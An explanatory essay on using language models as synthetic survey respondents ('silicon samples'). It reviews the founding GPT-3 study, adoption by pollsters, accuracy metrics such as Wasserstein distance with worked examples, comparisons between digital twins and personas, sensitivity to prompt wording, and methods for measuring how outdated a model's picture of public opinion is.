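# Language models as synthetic survey respondents, and how dated and skewed their picture of public opinion is

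## What a silicon sample is and who uses one

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces in place of human respondents, used to estimate what a population thinks. The researcher describes a person to the model (age, sex, race, party, state and so on), asks it to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. Each description is called a persona, and the model answering as that person is a synthetic respondent. If the persona is based on one real person's profile, which often includes their earlier survey answers, the synthetic respondent is called a digital twin. Some researchers skip the personas and ask the model what percentage of a population would pick each answer. Those percentages are called a stated distribution.

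A group at Brigham Young University named the method in 2022, and by 2026 polling companies, start-ups, election campaigns and people close to governments were trying it. Judging the results takes some knowledge of what ordinary surveys do and where a language model's answers come from.

### What a survey of people measures

In a probability survey, the pollster picks respondents at random, and everyone in the population has some chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, draws homes at random from a list of all US home addresses and writes to the people there by post, as its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, explains in *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Nobody can volunteer for such a survey, whereas an opt-in poll takes anyone who signs up.

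Random selection lets pollsters calculate the sampling error. If a share p of the population holds a view, and n randomly chosen people all answer, the estimate of p has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For 1,000 people and an even split, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way.

The weak spot is the assumption that everyone answers. *All polls are models now* (Morris, 2026) puts the response rate of Pew's telephone surveys at 36% in 1997 and 6% by 2018, and cites an estimate of 1.6% to 3.4% for the most rigorous probability surveys today. People who answer differ from people who don't, so pollsters weight the results. If graduates make up 35% of the population but 50% of the sample, each graduate's answer counts 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 times and each non-graduate's counts 0.65/0.50 = 1.3 times.

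Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who took part think like the people who did not. Eckman (2025) writes this condition, for volunteer samples, as E(Y | X, R) = E(Y | X), where Y is the opinion, X the traits used for weighting and R whether the person took part. A probability sample must meet the same condition once most people refuse to take part. The condition can fail badly. Before the 2020 election, weighted results from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, showed Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, but he won by 4.5. Morris reports that Trump supporters had been less likely to answer than other people with the same demographic and geographic traits.

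In a repeated survey, researchers ask a new sample the same question, in the same words, every year or every few years. Each round is called a wave. Measuring change in opinion, rather than just its level, requires at least two waves. A constant bias doesn't affect the measured change, because it cancels when one wave's result is subtracted from another's.

### Where a model's answers come from

A language model is a probability distribution over the next piece of text given the text so far, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Writers who mention a union card or a Sunday service express certain political views more often than chance would predict, and a model that predicts their text well has learned this association without anyone entering opinions by hand. A persona uses the association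 by changing the text so far, which changes the probability of each answer.

A model's training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. Developers then put most models through preference training, which adjusts them towards answers that people or other models rate highly. This makes the model a better assistant, but not obviously a better stand-in for the public. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US pollsters' professional body, notes that publicly available models are especially limited on emotionally charged topics because their developers have tuned them to avoid controversial positions (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*).

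A model's parameters stay fixed after release, so its answers do not reflect later changes in public opinion unless its developer issues a new version or the user supplies recent material in the prompt.

### The founding study

The Brigham Young group set out the idea in *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2020. Its training text ended in 2019, and it had none of the preference training that later chat models received.

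They began from an obvious objection, that the people who write on the internet are not the electorate. Their answer was to split the problem in two. Let V be a vote and B a person's background. Then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B), summed over all backgrounds.

GPT-3's own mix of backgrounds, P(B), is skewed, so "Out of One, Many" replaced it with the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), each written as a short first-person "backstory". The model had to supply only P(V | B), how a person of a given background votes, so the accuracy of the results depends on whether it gets that right.

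Argyle and colleagues defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background inside a model match those in real groups of people. They proposed four criteria for it.

- *Social science Turing test*: people cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: someone reading an answer can infer the background that produced it.
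- *Forward continuity*: the answer follows naturally from the background in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: the answers show the same relationships among ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do.

They set no numerical thresholds, and asked instead for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups.

In their first test, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans, using backstories matched to people who had done the same task. They hired 2,873 judges to read 7,675 lists. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Using GPT-3 for this test cost $29.

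Later writers cite the vote-choice test most, often loosely. Each backstory gave up to ten facts, including race, sex, age, ideology, party and church attendance, and ended with "In [year], I voted for". Argyle and colleagues took GPT-3's probabilities for the two main candidates, counted a Republican probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote, and compared that vote with the one the matching respondent had reported.

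| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 (average probability) | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Same vote, whole sample | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Same vote, strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Same vote, weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Same vote, pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

Much of that agreement comes from the party label. A person could match the 97% just by assuming that strong Republicans vote Republican. When Argyle and colleagues removed items from the backstories, party was a stronger cue than ideology, although no single item accounted for all of the accuracy. For pure independents, whose label doesn't help predict their vote, GPT-3's 2020 predictions were little better than chance.

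The 2020 column covers an election held after GPT-3's training text ended. Person-by-person agreement was the highest of the three years, but GPT-3's overall vote share, 47.2%, was the furthest from the respondents' own reports. It was off by 6 points, which is 12 points on the margin in a two-way race. This counts as a miss because the personas described those respondents, even though 47.2% is closer to the real result than their reports are.

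In a final test, which used only 2016 data, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to each of twelve survey questions from their answers to the other eleven. The strength of association between pairs of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.026 on average between GPT-3's answers and the human data.

Argyle and colleagues concluded that researchers of US politics could use silicon samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human subjects. They did not expect the model to match individuals. The study is now dated. It used an old model, covered one country, and mostly tested a two-way choice that most voters make along party lines. Later research has had to test whether the method also works for issue questions, more recent years and models that have been through preference training.

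### Who uses silicon samples, and who declines to

Silicon samples appeal because they are cheaper and faster than surveying people. *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, an April 2026 *New York Times* essay by Weatherby and Recht, describes a method that removes "the messy, costly part of asking people what they think". The essay's example is a maternal health story in which the news site Axios reported that most people trusted their doctors and nurses. The finding came from a simulation by Aaru, a New York start-up, and Axios said so only in a later correction.

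Investors and survey firms have put money into synthetic respondents. Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers, raised $100 million in February 2026, and the survey-software firm Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026). The British pollster YouGov bought Yabble, a synthetic-response company, in 2024, according to Key's *It's kind of like magic* (2026).

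Gallup has been more careful than most, and will not use simulated responses for its published population estimates or in place of people in its tracking research. It is considering using them to pretest questions, explore new concepts and model hard-to-reach groups. Starting in autumn 2025, it interviewed about 1,000 members of its probability-based panel in depth, and Simile's method uses those interviews and the members' survey answers to create their digital twins. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, say the early results were close enough to human answers to justify continuing, particularly for questions near the topics of the interviews.

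Political campaigns want to know overnight what voters think. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) describes a hypothetical campaign manager who asks a model, the morning after a debate, what undecided voters now think. Porter writes that the reply may be right, but no voter gave it. Key found that a British company, Prime Radiant, was building a tool to suggest what a mayoral campaign's canvassers should talk about on each street. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, has drawn up rules for parties considering simulated focus groups. Novelli told Karpas (2026), in an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that parties could use them for internal brainstorming, but not for decisions such as whether to enter an alliance or for learning how voters make sense of politics.

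Evidence that governments use silicon samples is thinner. Key cites a report in *The Spectator* that Morgan McSweeney, then Downing Street chief of staff, was experimenting with synthetic voters. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) describes public institutions modelling how rural voters might react to climate legislation, but doesn't name any of those institutions. Prime Radiant's co-founder told Key that policymakers have very little appetite for anything synthetic because it lacks credibility.

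The savings may also be smaller than they look. Rothschild and colleagues point out that online panels of real people are already fairly cheap, and that the groups most expensive to reach are probably the ones models imitate worst. They rank testing a draft questionnaire for broken logic as the safest use of synthetic respondents, filling gaps in human data as riskier, and replacing people altogether as the most dangerous.

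Pew will not use silicon samples to report opinion. Its rule, which Deane (2026) gives in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, is that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Pew does experiment with AI respondents, and Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins did a poor job of estimating the public mood. Better results would not remove Pew's objection, since Kennedy holds that the point of polling is to ask people. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago that runs large probability surveys, takes a similar position in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*.

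### Measurement or forecast

These policies reflect a dispute about what a silicon sample is. FiftyPlusOne, a site that averages polls, refuses to include them, and its statistical argument is the best one for treating a poll as a measurement. Averaging polls works because each poll rests on a finite number of separate people and because different pollsters make different mistakes. Synthetic respondents meet neither condition. Going from 500 of them to 50,000 adds more draws from the same model but no new information about the public. The standard-error formula would give those 50,000 answers a margin of error of 0.4 points, but that margin would describe only the model. Different models also draw on overlapping text, including old polls, so they tend to make similar errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

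The case for silicon samples starts from an argument by Morris, who does not defend them, that falling response rates have made every poll partly a model. Reweighting one pollster's interviews from a Wisconsin primary cut the error on the margin from about 24 points to about 10. In Morris's own national polls, different but defensible ways of weighting by party moved the Democratic lead from 7.1 points to 9.2. If pollsters already model this much, using a language model might simply extend the practice, and Marlar and Ritter call simulated responses an evolution of the modelling tradition. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, is baffled by the enthusiasm for silicon samples but grants that a forecaster need not talk to anyone, and that language models are excellent at prediction. Recht cites new work by the economist Eva Vivalt, in which models predicted the results of randomised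 trials published in 2026 with surprising accuracy.

Morris's point holds for polls, but not for a sample with no people in it. Weighting changes how much each fresh answer counts. Multilevel regression with poststratification, the more elaborate technique to which Rothschild and colleagues compare synthetic answers, fits a statistical model to survey answers and then adds up its predictions according to census counts. Both methods start with something people said recently. A pure silicon sample does not, so it is a forecast and needs a record of accuracy. Election forecasts can be checked against election results, but a forecast of what the public thinks about immigration can only be checked against a survey of people. That survey is imperfect too, as the ANES found in 2020, but its errors come from asking the public.

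### Old, skewed or too uniform

Anyone checking a silicon sample needs to look for three separate faults. Suppose that 60% of adults now favour some policy, up from 50% four years ago. A model whose picture of opinion is out of date may answer 50%. A model that draws its opinions from an unrepresentative group may answer 70%, because graduates wrote more of its training text and are more likely to favour the policy. Matching the personas to the census does not fix this if the model still answers like a graduate when the persona left school at 16. The skew is then in P(V | B), which Argyle and colleagues left to GPT-3. Finally, a model whose opinions vary too little within each party may have every Democrat in favour and every Republican against, when both parties are actually divided.

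The headline figure may not reveal any of these problems. The uniform model can produce 60% if the parties are the right size, and so can a model that is 10 points out of date and 10 points skewed towards graduates, if the two errors cancel out.

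## Drawing a silicon sample and scoring it against people

Researchers usually draw a silicon sample by giving the model one persona and one question at a time, with a fresh session for each question. The answers form a table with a row for each synthetic respondent and a column for each question, like the data file from an ordinary survey. Researchers can cross-tabulate the answers, compare subgroups, or ask a synthetic respondent follow-up questions.

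Asking so few questions per prompt is slow and probably unnecessary. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, reviewed 75 preprints and found that 66 used this method. They then compared it with putting all the questions in one prompt, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 30 synthetic copies of each of the 2,012 Singaporean respondents in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. Asking everything at once cut the running time from 335 hours to 50 and the cost from $604 to $302, and the answers fitted the human data at least as well. With both methods, the averages were moderately accurate, but the opinions were too alike.

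Digital twins follow the same procedure with a much longer description. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, the research on which Simile is based, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, then put each transcript in the prompt. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) instead used people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Twins are the natural choice for predicting particular people's answers, but someone has to interview those people first.

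A researcher can also use the model's probabilities for each option instead of its written answer. If the options are labeled A to D, the model assigns each letter a probability before it writes anything, and one request can collect all four. Argyle and colleagues did this for vote choice. In autumn 2026, several providers began selling "decision models", which return a probability for every point on a rating scale and write no text.

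Asking the model to state a group's distribution of answers takes the fewest requests, one per question and group. But it produces no individual respondents, so it can't show whether the people who favour one policy also favour another.

Market researchers also use a variant in which the model answers in free text and software places the answer on the scale by comparing it with reference statements. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which this method ranked the products by purchase intent with about 90% of the reliability that people show when asked twice.

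### The scores, and one worked example

Suppose people and a model answer the same question on a five-point scale, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The figures are invented.

| Percentage choosing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Gap | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| People, cumulative | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
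| Model, cumulative | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Cumulative gap | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Both averages are exactly 3, so anyone comparing only the averages would call the model perfect.

The *mean absolute error* is the average gap between the two sets of percentages. With K options, human shares pₖ and model shares qₖ,

mean absolute error = (1/K) · Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

The average gap in the example is (10 + 10 + 40 + 10 + 10)/5 = 16 points. Some researchers instead report the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the gaps. Here it is 0.40, so 40% of the model's answers would have to move to another option to match the human ones.

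Neither score takes account of how far the answers have to move. The Wasserstein distance, W, does, because it compares cumulative shares, Pₖ and Qₖ:

W = Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ| / (K − 1).

In the example, W = (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10)/4 = 0.15. Unlike mean absolute error, W accounts for how far along the scale a model misplaces people. If one model wrongly moves 10% of people from "agree" to "strongly agree" and another moves them from "agree" to "strongly disagree", the mean absolute error is 4 points for both, but W is 0.025 for the first and 0.075 for the second. For a yes-or-no question, W is the gap in the share answering yes.

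The *ratio of standard deviations* compares the spread of the model's answers with the spread of the human answers. In the example, the human standard deviation is √1.2 = 1.10 and the model's is √0.2 = 0.45, a ratio of 0.41. A ratio below 1 means that the synthetic respondents agree with one another more than the human respondents do.

*Accuracy person by person* is the share of people whose synthetic respondent gave the same answer they did. Calculating it requires each synthetic respondent to stand for a real person, and it can move in the opposite direction from the other scores. Suppose a model produced exactly the human percentages, 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10, but assigned the answers to people at random. Its mean absolute error and W would be zero and its ratio of standard deviations 1, yet it would match only 26% of people (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A model that answered 3 for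 everybody would do worse on those three scores but match 40%.

### Stated distributions do better than sampled answers

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three of these methods on the same questions. It asked models to answer as a particular group, such as Democrats or women. The questions came from Pew's American surveys and from international surveys, or asked which of 235 books people would read. The models gave their answers as token probabilities, a sequence of 30 answers, or a stated distribution. The table shows the average total variation distance from the human answers, so lower is better.

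| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in a row | Stated distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |

Giving every option an equal share, with no model, scores 0.363. All three sets of token probabilities did worse because they put nearly all the weight on one or two options. Rescaling the probabilities to flatten them helped the two OpenAI models a lot (GPT-4 improved to 0.273) but hardly helped Llama.

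A simpler test suggests that a lack of information about the public is only part of the trouble. Meister and colleagues told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to heads and tails were far from the figure in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages. They call the difference between stating a distribution and producing answers in those proportions the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". On the survey questions, the error from 30 answers in a row was larger than the error from the stated distribution, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 44% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of that error is unavoidable, since even 30 random draws from the true human distribution miss it by 0.115 on average.

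In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using a language model to estimate a group's survey answers. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 US adults, and split the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini twenty times to answer as a random member of the group, then asked it once what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

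Asking once for the whole distribution came closer to the human distribution than collecting twenty separate answers in 77% of cases, and lowered W by 0.107 on average. It improved the averages as well as the spread. The repeated answers were often identical all twenty times, which is accurate only when the group is close to unanimous, and in those cases repeated sampling sometimes did better. For the stated distributions, Gong and colleagues could also predict about half of the variation in W on new questions from the wording and the group alone, which would let a pollster guess in advance where the model will do badly. For the repeated answers, the same kind of prediction was worse than no prediction.

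This is good evidence for stated distributions when a researcher wants a group's percentages, but neither study compared them with a sample of many detailed personas. Both gave the model a coarse description, such as "Democrats" or "white conservative men". A thousand different, detailed personas would vary more than twenty repeats of one, and might narrow the difference. In the second study, GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included the 2022 survey, which came out seven months before the model's training cutoff.

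The error figures themselves are dated. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a total variation distance of only 0.061 for Claude Opus 5.5 on European opinion surveys, after the model had seen example data. The questions and prompts differ from the earlier benchmark, so the fall from 0.226 doesn't measure progress between the two Claude models. Meister and colleagues found that showing a model the real answers to five similar questions also improved every older model except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

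Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how the groups would answer. On the Pew and book questions, the guesses had an average error of 0.250, while GPT-4's stated distributions had a lower error of 0.204. But they point out that nobody would base a survey on participants' guesses about other people.

### Good totals, bad individual predictions

Matching a group's percentages is enough for a headline, but choosing which voters to contact, or measuring how opinion on one issue relates to opinion on another, requires each synthetic respondent to match the person it represents.

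Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested this on the Taiwan Election and Democratization Study, which interviewed 1,206 people by telephone after the January 2024 elections. Before running any tests, they divided the questions into two sets. The model received a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted that person's answers to 14 others. Both sets come from the same survey, despite the method's name. Each of the 14 had a related question among the 28. For example, a respondent's view of the economy over the past year might help predict their outlook for the next.

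The prompt also contained the percentages for the whole population, so matching the totals would have proved nothing. Ku and colleagues scored exact matches person by person.

| Method | Exact matches | Ratio of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | – |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
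| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| Random forest, demographics and 28 answers | 58.3% | 0.72 |

The language models worked "zero-shot", without seeing any other respondent's answers. The two statistical models were supervised baselines, trained on data from about 960 people who had answered the target questions. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, is a standard tool for this kind of prediction.

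Ku and colleagues stress that the best language model, Qwen3.5, reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training examples. That figure is generous, because predicting the most common answer for everyone already reaches 80% of the forest's accuracy. Over that baseline, the forest gained 11.7 points and Qwen3.5 gained 5.5, a little under half as much. The model's gain still has some value, particularly for a new question on which no forest could train, but it isn't enough to treat the synthetic respondents as stand-ins for the people they describe.

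Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, an answer that can mostly be predicted from party loyalty. On Taiwan's central political question, answered on a scale from 0 (independence) to 10 (unification), they averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the forest. Yet Qwen3.5's answers to that question had a standard deviation 1.12 times the human one, so the spread alone would have suggested that the model was doing well.

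Digital twins should do better here, and they did in Park and colleagues' study. The latest version tests Claude Opus 5.5 on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, after removing questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Source of the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% |
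| Twin from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin from a two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Twin from interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row matters because people change their answers. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency and report the result as "normalised accuracy". By that measure the best twins score 92% (72.8/79.5), but giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so a normalised figure means little without this baseline next to it.

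Peng and colleagues got much weaker results. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and asked participants and their twins the same questions. Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.83. Full twins averaged 0.748 and twins with only demographic details 0.746, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The correlation across people between the full twins' answers and the participants' own averaged just 0.20, though this was higher than the 0.145 for twins with only demographic details. The twins also estimated group averages poorly, and Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of all the twins was about as precise as the average of ten real people.

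The two studies' results probably differ because their questions did. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which a life-story interview is likely to touch on, while many of Peng and colleagues' questions had little to do with anything in the twins' profiles. Park and colleagues also found that interviews and survey answers didn't improve predictions of choices in economic games. Their newer model may also explain part of the difference.

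A synthetic sample can also match the human percentages on every question and still contain combinations of answers that no real person would give. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared respondents' answers across 100 questions and measured how far each real respondent was from the nearest synthetic one. They took the distance that 95% of real respondents fell within and divided it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest human neighbours. A score of 1 means the synthetic sample is as good as another human sample, and higher scores are worse. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing each answer separately from the human percentages, which removes any connection between answers, scored 1.16. The comparison is unfair to the models, which didn't have access to those percentages,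 but the baseline is still a low standard.

### Repeatable results can be wrong

Getting the same result from a silicon sample twice suggests that the model is consistent, but doesn't show that its answers match the public's. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested how far consistent answers can be from people's, in work summarised in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with people from an online panel and synthetic samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and compared 123 variables.

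The method used to generate the synthetic respondents made a large difference to their consistency. Asking for a whole batch in one prompt gave an average pass rate of 0.59 on the checks between waves. Generating respondents in sequence raised it to 0.75. A two-stage method, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples. However, agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every synthetic condition, so the more elaborate methods mostly made the models repeat their own errors more consistently.

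Perfect consistency would be a bad sign in a synthetic respondent, because people sometimes change their answers. Participants in Park and colleagues' study gave the same answer two weeks later only 79.5% of the time. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), a set of tests for synthetic respondents, therefore counts repeat agreement above or below the human level as an error.

### How much the prompt and the model matter

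Small changes to the prompt can move a result by more than the margin of error of an ordinary poll. In an unfinished draft from January 2026, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the profiles of 200 real respondents and asked it 30 policy questions. They repeated this 100 times, changing only the order in which the profiles listed facts such as age, race and ideology.

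The gap between the highest and lowest estimates ranged from 6 points, on increasing border patrols, to 20 points, on limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life. Support for cutting police spending ranged from 36%, a clear minority, to 52%, a majority. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and estimates typically differed from the average by only 1 to 4 points. Ordinary randomness between runs may explain some of the variation, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model. Still, a researcher who tries only one order can't tell whether the resulting estimate is typical or extreme. Running several orders and reporting the range takes little extra work.

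The choice of model matters as well. The draft's abstract counts 18 models, though its tables list 30, from small ones that run on a laptop to commercial ones such as GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Shor and colleagues compared their answers with those of about 17,700 people in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. Person by person, accuracy ranged from 61% to 72%. Because always picking the majority side is already right about 57% of the time, they also report the *proportionate reduction in error*:

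PRE = (E₁ − E₂)/E₁,

where E₁ is the number of errors from always picking the majority side and E₂ the number the model makes. The best model, Claude 3 Haiku, removed 35% of those errors and the worst removed 7%.

The average error in the overall share supporting each policy ranged from 8 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 24 for Tulu 3 8B, a small open model. Gemini was off by 30 points on its worst question. The totals also hid larger errors within the parties. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed Democrats' support by 18 points and Republicans' by 30, but it missed overall support by only 10 because the errors partly cancelled out.

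A newer model may not produce a better silicon sample. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, tested 47 text-generating models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, on a Lithuanian workplace survey. They combined scores for the distribution of answers, the correlations between questions and the differences between groups into a single score. In five of ten product lines, the newest release scored worse than an earlier one by more than chance would explain, and it did not score better by that much in any line. A pollster who has checked a silicon sample on one model therefore has to check it again after switching to its successor.

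They also tested 14 of the new decision models. The models' probabilities, averaged over the sample, were much closer to the human percentages than the same models' answers were when rounded to a single point on the scale. But all 14 predicted each person's answer less accurately than the percentages among the other respondents did. The profiles were part of the problem, since even a regression trained on data from 163 real employees, using the same details of age, job and employer, improved on those percentages by only 1%.

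## Finding out how old the model's picture of opinion is

A silicon sample can match a 2018 survey closely and still be wrong about the public today. A model's picture of opinion can be years older than its training cutoff. To estimate its age, researchers compare the model's answers with surveys that have repeated the same question in the same country over decades. Two large studies of this kind from autumn 2026 found that models usually describe a country fairly well at one point in time, but change the description far too little when the prompt names another year. They also report that the models' answers often fit an earlier survey better than the latest one, but this is weaker evidence of an old picture than it seems.

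### Why the picture can be older than the cutoff

Most of a model's training text dates from well before its cutoff. A model with a cutoff in early 2025, for example, has trained on decades of argument about abortion but only a few weeks or months of it from 2025. The basic training method doesn't give recent sentences more weight than old ones. Old text also keeps spreading, because pages stay online and other pages copy them.

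*Dated Data* (2024) describes a way to measure the effect. Researchers take versions of the same documents from different months, such as successive versions of Wikipedia articles, and measure the model's perplexity on each, a score for how badly it predicts the text. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's "effective cutoff" for that source. For many models, this differed drastically from the cutoff the developer reported. The paper attributes the mismatch to imperfect removal of duplicate pages before training and to the large amount of old text in new releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

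*Set the Clock* (2024) was an early attempt to remedy this by aligning Llama 2 to a chosen year. Llama 2 had a cutoff of September 2022, so the experiments used 2022, which the training text covered only partly, and 2021, which it should have covered fully.

A model may not have a single effective date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of small open models with a cutoff around 2023 on 18 recurring facts. Some answers were right for 2023, and others were right only for an earlier year. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports several partial cutoffs within some models, possibly one for each stage of training. So a model's picture of opinion on immigration could come from a different year than its picture of opinion on abortion.

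Asking the model for its cutoff doesn't help much. According to *LLMLagBench*, a model may give too early a date and also make up events from long after its training ended. Developers' stated cutoffs are approximate too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a model's knowledge may run a few months past the stated cutoff, for instance because developers collected preference data later. The release date is the only firm limit on what the model can know, unless the developer later adds new information to its standing instructions.

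An outdated answer doesn't look any less confident either. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about office-holders, football coaches and company owners. Asked who would be coaching Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel, who had left years before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error scored between 0.49 and 0.57 at identifying facts that had changed since training. A detector trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.83 to 0.95, but someone using a commercial model can't see that activity. Each question had a single right answer, so the result may not apply to percentages of opinion.

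The gaps between survey rounds, and between fieldwork and publication, add further delay. The latest published wave of the World Values Survey began in 2017, and by October 2026 the organisers had not released the next one. A model with a 2025 cutoff may therefore have seen no World Values Survey figures for Germany newer than those from 2018. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), which also covers dozens of countries, returns to most topics about once a decade. Its combined file on family and gender roles, which ends with the 2022 round, came out in 2026.

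A model's picture of opinion also gets older as people keep using it. *LLMLagBench* notes that major updates are rare because further training is impractical for large models and can damage what they have already learned. A pollster who in December 2026 uses a model with a January 2025 cutoff is almost two years behind, even without the other causes of delay.

### Dating the picture with repeated surveys

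The test needs a question from a repeated survey, with answer options that stayed the same.

1. Ask the model for a stated distribution for the country, without naming a year.
2. Calculate W, the distance between distributions introduced in the previous section, from this answer to the results of each survey.
3. Find the survey with the smallest W. This is the anchor wave, and the number of years between it and the latest survey is the lag.
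4. Ask again for an older year and a newer year, changing nothing in the prompt but the year.
5. Compare the change the model predicts with the change the surveys recorded:

magnitude ratio = W(model's older answer, model's newer answer) / W(older survey, newer survey).

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts as much change as the surveys recorded, and 0 means it gives the same answer for both years. W has no sign, so the researcher also has to check that opinion moved in the same direction in the model's predictions as in the surveys.

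*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Bangladesh, where the World Values Survey asked whether army rule is a good or bad way to govern. The survey figures below are real and the model's are invented.

| Percentage choosing | Very good | Fairly good | Fairly bad | Very bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 1996 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 23.1 | 70.1 |
| Survey, 2018 | 13.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 | 38.9 |
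| Model, asked about 1996 | 6 | 17 | 31 | 46 |
| Model, asked about 2018 | 10 | 23 | 31 | 36 |

Approval of army rule rose from about 7% to 39%. Adding up the surveys' percentages from left to right gives 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 for 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 for 2018. The gaps are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, so

W = (0.121 + 0.322 + 0.313)/3 = 0.25.

The model's cumulative percentages move by only 4, 10 and 10 points, so its W is 0.08. The magnitude ratio is 0.08/0.252, or about 0.32, which means the model predicted about a third of the change.

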